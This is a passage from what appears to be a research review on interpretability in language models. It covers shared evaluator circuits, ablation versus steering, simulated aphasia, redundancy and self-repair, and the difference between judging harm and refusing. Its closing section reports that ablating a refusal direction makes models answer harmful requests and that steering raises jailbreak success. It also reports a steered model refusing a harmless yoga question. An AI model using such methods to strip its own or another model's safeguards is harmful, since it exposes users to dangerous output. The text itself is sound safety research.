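The gradient measures how much the expected rating changes when each entry of the receiver's input changes slightly. If a sender writes (2, 1) for the good sentence and (0, 1) for the bad one, the difference is (2, 0). With a gradient of (0.3, 0.5), the connection accounts for 2 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.6 rating points. A single backward pass computes all the gradients for a pair of sentences, which matters because Gemma 3 12B has about 1.46 million candidate connections for the grammar task alone.

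The formula assumes that effects grow in proportion to the change, which isn't always true, so the researchers checked the rankings. They ran the model on one prompt of a pair, gave the top-ranked connections the values they had on the other prompt, and measured how much this closed the gap between the two prompts' ratings. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, 200 connections or fewer closed nearly all of the gap. Randomly chosen connections closed almost none of it.

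### A shared evaluator with separate formatters

Feldhus and colleagues also posed each item as a question with a one-word answer, such as "Yes" or "No", to separate judging from answering. They call the part shared by the rating and yes-or-no circuits the Latent Evaluator. The parts found in only one circuit are Task Formatters, which turn the judgment into a number or a word. In Gemma 3 12B, the two grammar circuits together contained 17 attention heads, of which three were in the evaluator, nine only in the rating circuit and five only in the yes-or-no circuit.

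This division would explain why Gemma 3 12B gave contradictory answers about the boy jumping into a lake, because the model would have one assessment and two imperfect ways of reporting it.

Circuits for different tasks overlapped too. The researchers measured overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. With the top 200 connections for each task in Gemma 3 12B, the overlap was 61% between grammar and logical consistency, and 49% between grammar and reply quality. If two circuits had 100 components each, a 49% overlap would mean they shared about 66.

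The figure for replies deserves less weight, because restoring the top 200 connections closed almost none of the gap in this model's ratings of replies. Since the circuit accounts for so little of those ratings, we can't learn much from it about which components they need.

The overlap in specific connections was lower, between 16% and 42% across pairs of tasks. But this measure is unstable even within one task. When the researchers split the grammar pairs in half and traced a circuit for each half in Gemma 3 12B, the two circuits shared only 35% of their top 100 connections.

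Some of the overlap may also come from the prompts, which all asked for a rating from 1 to 5. Changing a prompt's wording can change the circuit a lot. In the most extreme case, renaming the labels in the similarity prompt and rephrasing its question produced a circuit in Qwen2.5 7B that shared only 18% of its top 50 connections with the original, less than circuits for different tasks usually share. The overlap rose to 42% for the top 200 connections.

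### Removing the evaluator

Components that several judgments share might not be specific to judging, and a model could need them for almost anything. To find out, Feldhus and colleagues set to zero the components that the evaluators for grammar, logical consistency and similarity had in common, then tested what the models still knew.

Removing several MLP layers damages a model regardless of what those layers do, so as a control, the researchers removed an equal number of randomly chosen heads and MLP layers from outside the evaluator, and repeated this three times. The table shows accuracy on MMLU multiple-choice questions about clinical knowledge.

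| Model | Components removed | Intact | Evaluator removed | Random components removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 head, 9 MLP layers | 78% | 48% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 MLP layers | 76% | 47% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3 heads, 4 MLP layers | 79% | 18% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2 MLP layers | 88% | 85% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3 MLP layers | 79% | 82% | 80% |

Feldhus and colleagues call every model except Gemma 3 12B modular, because removing the evaluator from those four models generally did no more damage than removing random components. On the five question-answering tests they used for this comparison, the only exception was a difference of about one point on fact-checking in Llama.

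This is a lenient standard. Without its evaluator, Qwen2.5 7B fell from 56% to 25% on abstract algebra, the score expected from guessing among four options. The researchers also asked it to complete simple factual statements, with no options to choose from. Removing the evaluator cut its accuracy from 45% to 5%, and removing random components cut it to 3%, so the comparison can't show that the evaluator is separate from recall. In Gemma 3 27B, neither removal had much effect on clinical knowledge, but accuracy at completing factual statements fell from 59% to 46% without the evaluator and was 62% without random components. By the researchers' own standard, this model's evaluator is entangled with recall, although they count the model as modular.

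The controls may also have been too destructive. They matched the evaluator in the number and type of components but not in depth, and the evaluator lies mainly in the middle and late layers. If early layers matter more for everything a model does, removing the evaluator will look harmless compared with random removals that include early layers.

The evidence that judgment collapses comes from a different intervention. The researchers replaced the values of the evaluator's connections, one after another, with values from the opposite prompt, and the ratings collapsed once enough had been replaced. But giving a model the values for a bad sentence should lower its rating of a good one, and there is no reason to expect it to affect the model's medical knowledge. A fair test of specificity would apply the same intervention to both judgment and medical knowledge.

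### The exception

In Gemma 3 12B, removing the evaluator reduced the clinical knowledge score to 18%, much lower than removing random components did. The evaluator's three attention heads caused much of this drop. Zeroing them alone lowered scores on three MMLU subjects by 14 to 18 percentage points, while zeroing three random heads made no clear difference.

Feldhus and colleagues interpret this as a sign that judgment and knowledge are entangled. But zeroing the three heads didn't change the model's 60% accuracy at completing factual statements, so the heads probably don't store facts. They may help the model choose the best of several answers, which is a kind of judgment. Zeroing the evaluator's MLP layers as well reduced factual accuracy to 50%.

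The circuits for answering factual questions also suggest that the evaluator does something broader than rating texts. Even in Qwen2.5 7B, which counts as modular, the circuit for deciding whether a claim is true included between 49% and 64% of the evaluator's components, depending on how many examples the researchers used to trace it. The circuit for yes-or-no questions that require some reasoning included between 82% and 90%. Random sets of components would include about 5%.

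### Can a grammar judgment move other judgments?

If grammar shares an evaluator with other judgments, a vector built from grammar ratings should affect them too. Feldhus and colleagues built such a vector from the average difference between the evaluator's activations on good and bad sentences, then added twice the vector while the models made other judgments. In Qwen2.5 7B, the average rating for logical consistency rose from 2.75 to 4.94, and for similarity from 2.86 to 4.95.

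Random vectors of the same length didn't have this effect. In Gemma 3 12B, the grammar vector raised ratings of logical consistency from 3.48 to 3.82, but each of ten sets of random vectors lowered them to between 1.90 and 2.80.

This could mean that the models represent quality the same way for grammar and for logic. A simpler possibility is that the vector encodes "answer with a high number". With the grammar vector added, Qwen2.5 7B rated almost everything close to 5, whether it was good or bad.

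Steering from one answer format to another doesn't show whether models have one evaluation circuit or several. The researchers built a vector from yes-or-no questions about similarity, but it didn't work when they added it while the models rated similarity. The average rating fell from 2.86 to 2.08 in Qwen2.5 7B and hardly moved in Gemma 3 27B. The researchers blame the formatters, which they think can't turn a yes-or-no signal into a number. But steering would also fail if the ratings depended on a vector that only meant "answer with a high number", because yes-or-no questions wouldn't produce that vector.

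A transplant experiment gives a better answer, at least for Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers recorded the evaluator's activations while the model gave an item a high rating, then inserted them while it gave a one-word verdict on a bad item. This turned at least 99% of the negative verdicts positive for logical consistency, similarity and replies, and all 26 tested for grammar. The model answered with words such as "Yes" and never with "5", so the transplanted activations must have carried more than a number.

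Results were much less consistent in the other models. The same transplant changed 11 of 12 grammar verdicts in Qwen2.5 14B, but only 15% in Gemma 3 12B and none in Gemma 3 27B. Together, the results are good evidence for a judgment independent of answer format in one small model, but mixed evidence for larger ones. The small model is the same one in which Cho and colleagues reversed the moral and grammar vectors.

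Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, found another evaluative signal that works across subjects. In 300 conversations where a model guesses a hidden rule, such as using a dash, they compared activations just before and just after the text satisfied the rule. Adding the resulting vector to Qwen3 8B made the model more likely to call its solutions to competition mathematics problems correct and less likely to reconsider them. It also made the model write shorter programs with fewer comments.

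One direction can therefore change a model's confidence in both mathematics and code. But that direction tracks whether the model's own work is going well, and a model can be confident about an answer that would harm someone.

### Did any of the items concern safety?

Of the tasks Feldhus and colleagues studied, rating chatbot replies comes closest to judging safety. They took these items from *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark that pairs a better reply with a worse one and includes a safety section. For 136 questions that a responsible model shouldn't answer, the better reply is harmless and the worse one contains harmful information. Other items test for excessive caution with requests that sound dangerous but aren't, so the better reply answers the question and the worse one refuses.

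Feldhus and colleagues used 150 to 200 pairs from the benchmark and don't say how many, if any, came from its safety section. They also required both prompts in a pair to have the same number of tokens, which probably excluded many safety items, since a refusal and a full answer usually differ in length.

Any remaining safety items would still not have measured safety judgments directly. The models rated how "helpful and aligned" a reply was, which mixes harm with usefulness. For example, refusing to explain how to boil an egg is safe but deserves a low rating. The models also weren't good at this task. Their ratings correlated with the benchmark's labels at .28 to .52, compared with .71 to .88 for similarity.

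Several quite different judgments in the study seem to pass through the same evaluator as a grammar rating, so a harm rating plausibly would too. The study did not test this prediction.

### Grammar tasks with little in common

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, looked for a different division, between formal and functional language ability. Formal ability means getting the form of language right, and functional ability means using language to reason, recall facts or follow a story. Brain-imaging studies suggest that people use different brain regions for the two, although some neuroscientists dispute this.

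The researchers traced circuits for five formal and five functional tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In one formal task, a model had to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" instead of "is". In one functional task, it had to name the capital of France.

Hanna and colleagues replaced activations with those from a contrasting prompt, such as "The key on the cabinet", rather than setting them to zero. A component's output is almost never zero in normal use, so a drop in performance after zeroing may only mean that the unusual values disrupt later layers.

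Removing a component can show that a task needs it, but not that a set of components is enough for the task. To test that, the researchers kept a circuit intact, replaced everything outside it and calculated:

faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with everything replaced) / (full model's score − score with everything replaced)

A value of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model. The circuit chosen for each task was the smallest that reached at least .85. The average size of these circuits ranged from 0.7% of a model's connections, for verb agreement, to 3%, for a task about the colours of objects.

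Measured by overlap, there was no single grammar circuit. The median overlap between two tasks was .11. Between two formal tasks it was .15, only slightly higher than the .11 between a formal and a functional task. Every circuit used every MLP layer, and most of the connections that all the tasks shared ran between MLP layers.

A different measure did separate the two kinds of task. The researchers ran each task on the circuit for another and measured its faithfulness there:

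| Circuit and task | Median faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Two different formal tasks | .11 |
| Two different functional tasks | .14 |
| One formal and one functional task | .01 or .05, depending on the direction |

These values are low. The circuit for one formal task typically recovered only 11% of a model's performance on another. But when the researchers grouped the tasks by which circuits could perform them, all the formal tasks fell into one group. The separation was clearer when they traced whole components or individual neurons. Overlap counts every connection equally, whereas faithfulness depends more on the connections that have large effects, so formal tasks may share a few important connections among many unimportant ones.

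These results don't contradict the much higher overlaps that Feldhus and colleagues found, because Hanna and colleagues tested whether models *produced* the right word. A model could use different circuits to produce correct verbs and correct plurals but a single evaluator to rate sentences containing either. Such a model might still notice a wrong verb after damage to the circuit that produces correct ones, and if the evaluator were damaged, it might write good English but be unable to rate it.

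### Lesions that imitate aphasia

Aphasia is a loss of language ability after brain damage. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) damaged five models of about a billion parameters to see whether damaging different parts produced different symptoms. Each time, they set between 25% and 100% of the weights in one matrix of one layer to zero. Each layer has four such matrices in attention and three in the MLP.

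The damaged models answered 20 prompts from a text-based aphasia test, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the symptoms in their 112,426 answers. At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of answers after MLP damage and 56.8% after attention damage.

The mix of symptoms also differed slightly. MLP damage caused relatively more unclear, formulaic or off-topic text, while attention damage caused relatively more problems with fluency and word forms. The distance between the two symptom profiles was 3.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 5.7), and it grew to 8.1 points when the researchers zeroed whole matrices. The difference remained when they compared lesions that caused similar numbers of symptoms. Replacing the weights with their average instead of zero gave similar results.

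This is a weak crossed pattern like the one Plaut found in his reading network. Damage to either part can cause every type of symptom, in somewhat different proportions, so neither part is a module for grammar or for meaning. The models also didn't reproduce human syndromes. In a sample that speech specialists labelled, 50 of 306 human texts fitted a classical type of aphasia, but none of 255 model texts did.

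The effect of a lesion depends on its depth, which supports the worry about random controls. Models omitted function words and word endings most often after damage to their earliest layers, while lesions in roughly the last 30% of layers had almost no effect. Feldhus and colleagues studied larger models, which may behave differently, but a control matched for depth would be safer.

### When lesions and steering disagree

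*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) used both methods to try to give 11 models two types of aphasia. People with Broca's aphasia speak haltingly and leave out grammatical words, whereas people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. If the two types depended on different components, this would suggest that models handle grammar and meaning partly separately.

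The researchers prompted the models to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. A classifier then labelled the answers. The researchers had trained it on transcripts from patients and healthy speakers, and on garbled output from damaged models so that it could distinguish aphasia from other breakdowns.

The search for a lesion first ranked the attention heads by how much switching off each one alone made the answer resemble the target type. It then switched off more and more heads in that order until the classifier gave the target type a probability above .5, and restored any that weren't necessary. The search produced Broca-like answers in 15 of 22 combinations of model and task, and Wernicke-like answers in 17.

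The lesions for the two types shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion, three times the overlap expected by chance. The researchers also built difference-of-means steering vectors from the transcripts of patients and healthy speakers. The Broca and Wernicke vectors pointed in similar directions, with median cosine similarities between .79 and .90. So far, the results of both methods indicated that the deficits had a lot in common.

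On new prompts, steered models showed the intended type of aphasia in 67 of 153 answers, while lesioned versions of the same models did so in 1 of 139. The lesions still caused general damage. On a short test of comprehension and repetition, the lesioned models got a median of 4 of 15 items right, compared with 8.5 for the intact models.

Part of the explanation is probably how the researchers chose the interventions. They selected each set of heads for its effect on a single answer, while they averaged each vector over dozens or hundreds of transcripts. If a search tries many sets of heads and keeps the one that produces the desired output, the result is likely to depend on accidental features of that prompt. Searching for heads that have the same effect on several prompts would make the comparison fairer.

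The lesions also behaved unlike damage to a grammar or meaning module. In the median lesion, 83% of the heads could each remove the target symptoms when restored alone. But 80% of the resulting answers were garbled, and only 13% resembled normal speech. If the heads formed a grammar module, restoring one should have brought the answer closer to normal.

Removing a lesion's own aphasia direction from the activations eliminated the target symptoms in 53 of 54 lesioned models, but removing a random direction did the same in 50 or 51. The result is therefore not good evidence that the aphasia direction caused the symptoms. In both cases, most of the models produced garbled text instead of recovering.

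Ablation and steering can give different results even when the lesions and vectors are well chosen. Steering acts on the combined output of all the heads, so it could have a large effect even when removing any one head does little. Conversely, removing an MLP layer could ruin a judgment by removing something the model needs that is unrelated to the steering direction.

Cho and colleagues found partly separate moral and grammar directions. This finding is also compatible with a shared evaluator, since the same component could write along either direction depending on the question.

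### Where a selective failure could start

On balance, the ablation evidence suggests that several kinds of rating share an evaluator, and that particular tasks or answer formats need additional components. The evidence for sharing is strongest in Qwen2.5 7B, where the transplants worked. The evidence that the shared part is used only for judging is much weaker.

Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) report a similar mixture for languages in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*. They measured how well six models' activations predicted brain activity in people listening to a story in English, Chinese or French. Zeroing a small set of weights important for all three languages reduced prediction accuracy by 60%, while zeroing weights important for one language mainly affected predictions for that language's native speakers. But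 zeroing the shared weights was hardly selective, since it raised Qwen2.5 7B's perplexity on ordinary English text from 6.75 to about 3.8 million.

If harm ratings also use the shared evaluator, damaging it should disrupt safety and grammar judgments together. A failure of grammar judgments alone would need another explanation. The damage could be in the components that detect errors in the sentence, or grammar verdicts could have narrower margins.

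Selective failure could also start in the formatters. When Feldhus and colleagues disrupted more and more of the evaluator's connections, one-word verdicts consistently survived more damage than ratings on a scale. If an experiment asked for a grammar rating from 1 to 5 but a safety verdict of "safe" or "unsafe", safety could therefore appear more robust because of the answer format. Asking both questions in both formats would reveal this effect.

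## Could redundancy explain why safety judgments resist?

Redundancy could explain the resistance if safety judgments have spare components and grammar judgments don't. Language models compensate for some kinds of internal damage, and researchers have measured this effect since 2022. They used tasks such as completing sentences, recalling facts and judging whether statements are true, so applying their results to judgments of harm is an extrapolation.

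Cho and colleagues needed double ablation, but this is weak evidence of redundancy because a moral vector that captured only part of the moral signal would have given much the same result.

### Copies, alternative routes and spread-out signals

The simplest kind of redundancy is identical copies, such as three attention heads that detect harm in the same way. If a request makes one head fail, it will make the others fail too.

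Different parts can also do the same job in different ways. The biologists Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally called this degeneracy in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems* (2001). In the genetic code, for example, several three-letter sequences of DNA can specify the same amino acid. A language model might recognise a dangerous request from words such as "detonator" or from a stated plan to hurt someone. Either would be enough to identify most requests about bombs, but if a request avoided the obvious words, the model would have to rely on the stated plan. The same judgment could therefore look redundant or fragile depending on the texts used to test it.

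The neuroscientists Cathy Price and Karl Friston applied the idea to brain damage in *Degeneracy and cognitive anatomy* (2002). If either of two brain systems can support an ability, patients who lose only one keep the ability, so studying them won't reveal that either system contributes to it.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), a study of Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, offers the closest parallel in language models. It found that varying the inputs to a circuit search produced circuits that differed in structure but were functionally interchangeable. Finding different circuits for safety and grammar would therefore not be enough to show that the circuits are specialised. A researcher would also have to run each task on the other's circuit, as Hanna and colleagues did for formal and functional language tasks.

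A single signal can also be spread over several directions in the residual stream. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) cites earlier evidence that some features occupy several dimensions. Suppose a model computes a harm score by adding the amounts along four perpendicular directions, and each contributes 2 units, for a total of 8. Ablating one direction lowers the score to 6, but steering can subtract 8 units along that direction and lower it to 0. Spreading a signal out therefore protects it much better from ablation than from steering.

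In all these cases, the redundant components are already working before the damage. A model can also compensate afterwards through self-repair, in which later components change their output because an earlier one is missing.

### A judgment can be both redundant and separate

Suppose attention heads A and B can each detect harm alone, and head C detects grammatical errors. Suppose also that A and B don't affect grammar judgments and C doesn't affect safety judgments. Safety judgments then have their own circuitry, and that circuitry is redundant.

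Removing one head at a time from this model would be misleading. Grammar judgments would fail without C, but safety judgments would survive the loss of either A or B. A researcher might conclude that safety has no circuitry of its own, even though it has two heads and grammar has only one. To see the other half of the double dissociation, where safety judgments fail and grammar judgments survive, the researcher would have to remove A and B together.

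Redundancy could explain why safety judgments resist steering when grammar judgments don't, but only if safety has more of it, perhaps in the components that detect harm before the evaluator uses their output. Redundancy in shared components would protect both judgments. For example, if safety ratings also used the evaluator that Feldhus and colleagues traced, a backup for that evaluator would protect grammar ratings too.

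### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, finishes a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John then hands a drink to someone. The right answer is "Mary". They traced a circuit of 26 attention heads, including three "name movers" that copy the right name to the output. When they knocked out the name movers, other heads, which served as backups, began copying the name.

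Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how well this works using the model's decision margin, the difference between its scores for the right name and the wrong one. Removing the three name movers reduced the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all 11 heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the summed effects of removing each one alone.

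To test whether the backups' increased output affected the answer, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers again but held the backups at their normal output. This lowered the margin by a further 0.57, so the increase did help to preserve the answer.

A larger model does something similar when it recalls facts. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They then replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output on other prompts. In response, a later attention layer often contributed more to the original answer, and some later MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the model's preferred answer, lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of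 the lost score.

Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. But the Chinchilla model also compensates for lost components, and it was trained without dropout, so there must be at least one other cause. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself sometimes breaks components, which would favor models that can cope with the loss.

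### Repair is partial and noisy

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair in ordinary text by removing individual heads from several families of models. They defined it as:

self-repair = change in the correct word's score − change in the head's direct contribution

Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to the score of the correct next word. Removing it would lower the score by 0.5 if nothing else changed, but the score falls by only 0.2. The self-repair is the difference, 0.3, and full repair would be 0.5.

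Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one word to the next. It sometimes overcompensated, so the model predicted the word better without the head.

Some of this repair is a by-product of how the model calculates its scores. Before choosing a word, a model rescales the residual stream to a standard size, often with LayerNorm. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the rescaling amplifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this makes up for roughly 30% of the head's direct effect.

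Another part of self-repair comes from erasure. Suppose one head adds 1 to a word's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net effect of 0.3. Removing the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1. The formula counts the 0.7 difference as repair, although no other component has taken over the head's function. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in the Mary and John task to two heads that normally lower the right name's score.

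A safety judgment could survive the loss of a head for either of these reasons, even if the model had no other way to recognise harm. Researchers can test for the rescaling effect by keeping the scaling factors fixed. When Gong and colleagues did this, the backup heads' importance still grew about 80% as much, so rescaling explains little of what those heads do.

Some abilities seem to have no backup of this kind. Rushing and Nanda noticed that induction heads, which help a model continue repeated sequences, didn't seem to be repaired, though they call this evidence anecdotal. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more systematic search in four models. The researchers removed the circuit for animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things, then searched again and found almost nothing that could replace it, though they could have missed a backup spread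 thinly over many components. Redundancy in one task is therefore little reason to expect it in safety judgments.

### Do backups switch on?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that damage activates a dormant backup. They asked four models, including Qwen2.5 7B, whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the total effect on the verdict.

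The researchers then varied the signal from those neurons in steps. On their scale, a dose of 1 is the normal signal and −1 is the signal for the opposite verdict. At 0, halfway between them, the signal doesn't favour either verdict. Within this range, the contribution of a later component followed a nearly straight line:

contribution to the verdict = baseline + slope × dose

Suppose a component has a baseline of 1 and a slope of −3. It contributes −2 at the normal dose, 1 at a dose of 0 and 4 at −1. It normally works against the verdict and gradually comes to support it as the main signal weakens, without switching on at any particular dose. Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight. Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. They picked components linked to words about truth and falsehood, so counterweights may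 be less common elsewhere in the models.

Gong and colleagues describe their backups as dormant, but their measurements fit this account fairly well. The backup heads already contributed 0.57 in the intact model, and their response grew as more name movers were removed. Ahmad and colleagues also tested ten heads from the same GPT-2 circuit. The seven that followed the straight-line rule were all counterweights.

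Counterweights would make a judgment robust even if the model had no backup components. They could also reduce the effect of double ablation, because they respond even more strongly to a reversed signal than to a missing one. In Cho and colleagues' experiment, counterweights in later layers might have offset some of the damage from reversing the moral vector.

Coping with damaged text is a different ability from coping with damage to the model itself. The moral ratings in that study hardly changed when the sentences were full of errors, but this is weak evidence of redundancy. A model that understands "I abandons me childrens" might still fail if it lost an attention head. Garg and Beck studied recovery from damaged text by deleting, replacing or misspelling parts of a model's input. One of their models, a small transformer trained only on undamaged number sequences, could often still continue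 a damaged sequence correctly.

### Recovering from steering in mid-answer

Models sometimes recover from steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and academic subjects while steering them towards unrelated topics. When Llama 3.3 70B was asked how to calculate probabilities and steered towards body positions, it began by discussing standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation of probability, although the steering was still on.

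The model restarted in this way in 7.4% of its steered responses and improved its answer in 3.8%. The four smaller models recovered less than 1% of the time. Without steering, none of the models restarted in 7,892 trials.

To investigate the cause, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many separate features. They identified 26 features whose activity differed between relevant and irrelevant answers. Ablating all of them cut the share of responses with a restart by about 25%, from 7.4% to 5.5%, while ablating random features with similar activity didn't reduce recovery. The identified features therefore seem to contribute to restarts, but most restarts still happened without them.

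Much of the recovery depends on text the model has already written. When the researchers gave the unsteered model the irrelevant opening of a steered response, it restarted 7% to 13.5% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model on the same prompts. About 95% of the unsteered model's restarts improved the answer, compared with about half of the steered model's. Irrelevant text can therefore trigger a restart without the model detecting a change to its activations.

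Another control tested whether relevant text keeps the steered model on topic after a restart. The model's continuations scored 8.7 out of 100 for relevance when it started from nothing, 30.4 when it started from a relevant passage written without steering, and 54.5 after its own corrections. So relevant text accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest might come from the wording of the correction or from something inside the model.

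This is resistance to changing the subject, and it is weak evidence about safety ratings. A model that answers with a single number writes no off-topic text that it could notice, and it has no room to start again. A steered safety rating could also be wrong while staying on topic. McKenzie and colleagues didn't test steering towards harmful content, which they list as an open question.

### Removing two parts together

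The most direct test for redundancy is to remove two components separately and then together. Suppose removing head A lowers the accuracy of a model's safety judgments by 2 percentage points, removing head B also lowers it by 2, and removing both lowers it by 45. The interaction is the damage that the separate removals don't account for:

interaction = loss from both − loss from A − loss from B = 45 − 2 − 2 = 41

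If the heads contributed independently to accuracy, the interaction would be about zero. If A only passed information to B, removing either might lower accuracy by 30 points and removing both might still lower it by 30, giving an interaction of −30. The large positive value suggests that either head is nearly enough by itself to maintain accuracy.

It doesn't show that one head compensates for the other. Suppose each safety judgment has a margin of 7.5, to which A and B contribute 3.65 each, and neither ever changes its output. The logistic formula that converts margins into accuracy gives these losses:

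| Removed | Margin lost | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.65 | 2 |
| B | 3.65 | 2 |
| Both | 7.30 | 45 |
| **Interaction** | **0** | **41** |

The interaction of 41 appears only because damage is measured by accuracy, which barely changes until the margin is nearly gone. If B compensated for the loss of A, removing A alone would reduce the margin by less than 3.65, and the interaction would be positive in the margin too. Gong and colleagues found this in the Mary and John task, using the margin to measure damage.

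Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads, so testing every pair would mean testing 523,776 combinations. Testing pairs can also miss redundancy, because if any one of three heads is enough, removing two will do little harm. Gong and colleagues instead remove a set of heads already known to matter, then measure how much more damage removing each remaining head does than it did in the intact model. This takes about two runs per head.

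A large loss from removing two heads together can also come from general damage. As a control, Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads whose removal did about as much harm as removing the name movers. The known backups were not unusually important afterwards, so their growing importance was a response specifically to losing the name movers. For safety judgments, a researcher would also need to check that removing both heads left grammar judgments and unrelated tasks largely intact.

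### More redundant, or just stronger?

Cho and colleagues offered redundancy and strength as possible reasons why single ablation of the moral vector was unreliable. To see whether the need for double ablation supports either explanation, let f be the share of the moral signal that lies along the vector. Single ablation removes this share, leaving 1 − f of the signal, while double ablation reverses it, leaving 1 − 2f.

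Suppose f is 0.3 and the model's ratings contain a fixed amount of random noise, chosen to match the normal correlation with human ratings in Qwen2.5 7B:

| Intervention | Moral signal left | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | .92 |
| Single ablation | 0.7 | .85 |
| Double ablation | 0.4 | .68 |

I chose f to reproduce the observed drop to .68, so the match is not evidence for the model. But the example shows how single ablation could have an effect too small to measure reliably on 68 sentences, while double ablation has a clear effect.

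Redundancy could explain why f is only 0.3, if other components write the remaining 70% of the signal along other directions. But a model with no redundancy could give the same result if a single component writes the whole signal and the researchers' vector is a poor estimate of the direction it uses. In that case f is the square of the cosine similarity between the vector and that direction, so a similarity of 0.55 gives an f of about 0.3.

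A stronger signal would help too. If the moral signal were twice as large and the noise stayed the same, the correlation after double ablation would be .88 instead of .68. But strength alone can't protect a judgment from single ablation, because if the whole signal lay along the vector, ablation would remove all of it.

The claim that morality is more redundantly represented than grammar also requires evidence that ablating a single grammar vector damages grammar ratings more than ablating a single, equally accurate moral vector damages moral ratings. Even that would show only that more of the moral signal lies outside its vector. Finding out whether one component or several produce that signal would require removing the components themselves.

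## Does judging harm use the same machinery as refusing?

Judging harm and refusing share only part of their machinery. Language models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from their decision to refuse it, and steering can make a model refuse a harmless request that it still classifies as harmless. But the harm signal normally influences refusal, and in at least one model, removing the refusal direction also damages moral judgments.

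The distinction helps explain why moral ratings largely survived when Cho and colleagues reversed the moral vector, even though steering easily disturbs refusal. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026), steering six open models for purposes unrelated to refusal raised the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals) by up to 57 percentage points in some cases and lowered it by up to 50 in others. *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) reports that steering raised the average success rate from 1.5% to 12.5% in Llama 3.1 8B. These rates measure the models' behaviour, not their judgments of harm.

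### A direction for refusal or for harm?

The idea of a refusal direction comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. In each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, they found one direction that controlled refusal. Ablating it made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

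The direction was the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. Chat models refuse nearly all of the harmful ones and almost none of the harmless ones, so this difference could represent harmfulness, refusal or both. The yoga answer is also ambiguous. Steering may have made the model treat yoga as dangerous, or start refusing and then give the kind of reason refusals usually contain.

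### Two tokens and an inverted question

To separate judging harm from refusing, Zhao and colleagues studied harmful requests that Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models accepted and harmless ones that they refused. They recorded the models' activations at the last token of the request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after some formatting tokens. They then checked whether the activations for each mistake were closer to those for correctly refused harmful requests or to those for correctly accepted harmless ones.

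| Mistake | At the end of the request, closer to | At the end of the prompt, closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, accepted | Harmful requests | Accepted requests |
| Harmless request, refused | Harmless requests | Refused requests |

Activations therefore seem to reflect harm at the last token of the request, and the response the model is about to give at the last token of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues point out a weakness in this evidence: if a model accepted a harmful request because it had misjudged the request as harmless, the activation at the last token of the prompt would resemble one from a harmless request even if that token represented harm. They also tested neighbouring tokens, and only the last token of the request showed the harm pattern in all the models.

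They therefore steered the models with one direction from each token. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either one made the models refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates couldn't show which direction represented harm.

Their solution was the reply inversion task. The prompt describes a request, asks whether it could cause harm, and tells the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A harmful request now calls for a word that usually signals agreement, and a harmless one for a word that usually signals refusal. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with two requests:

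| Request | No steering | Steered along the harm direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

Steering along the harm direction changed the model's verdict on both requests, but steering along the refusal direction left its verdict on the cake unchanged. The researchers conclude that steering along the refusal direction tends not to reverse the model's judgment of harm.

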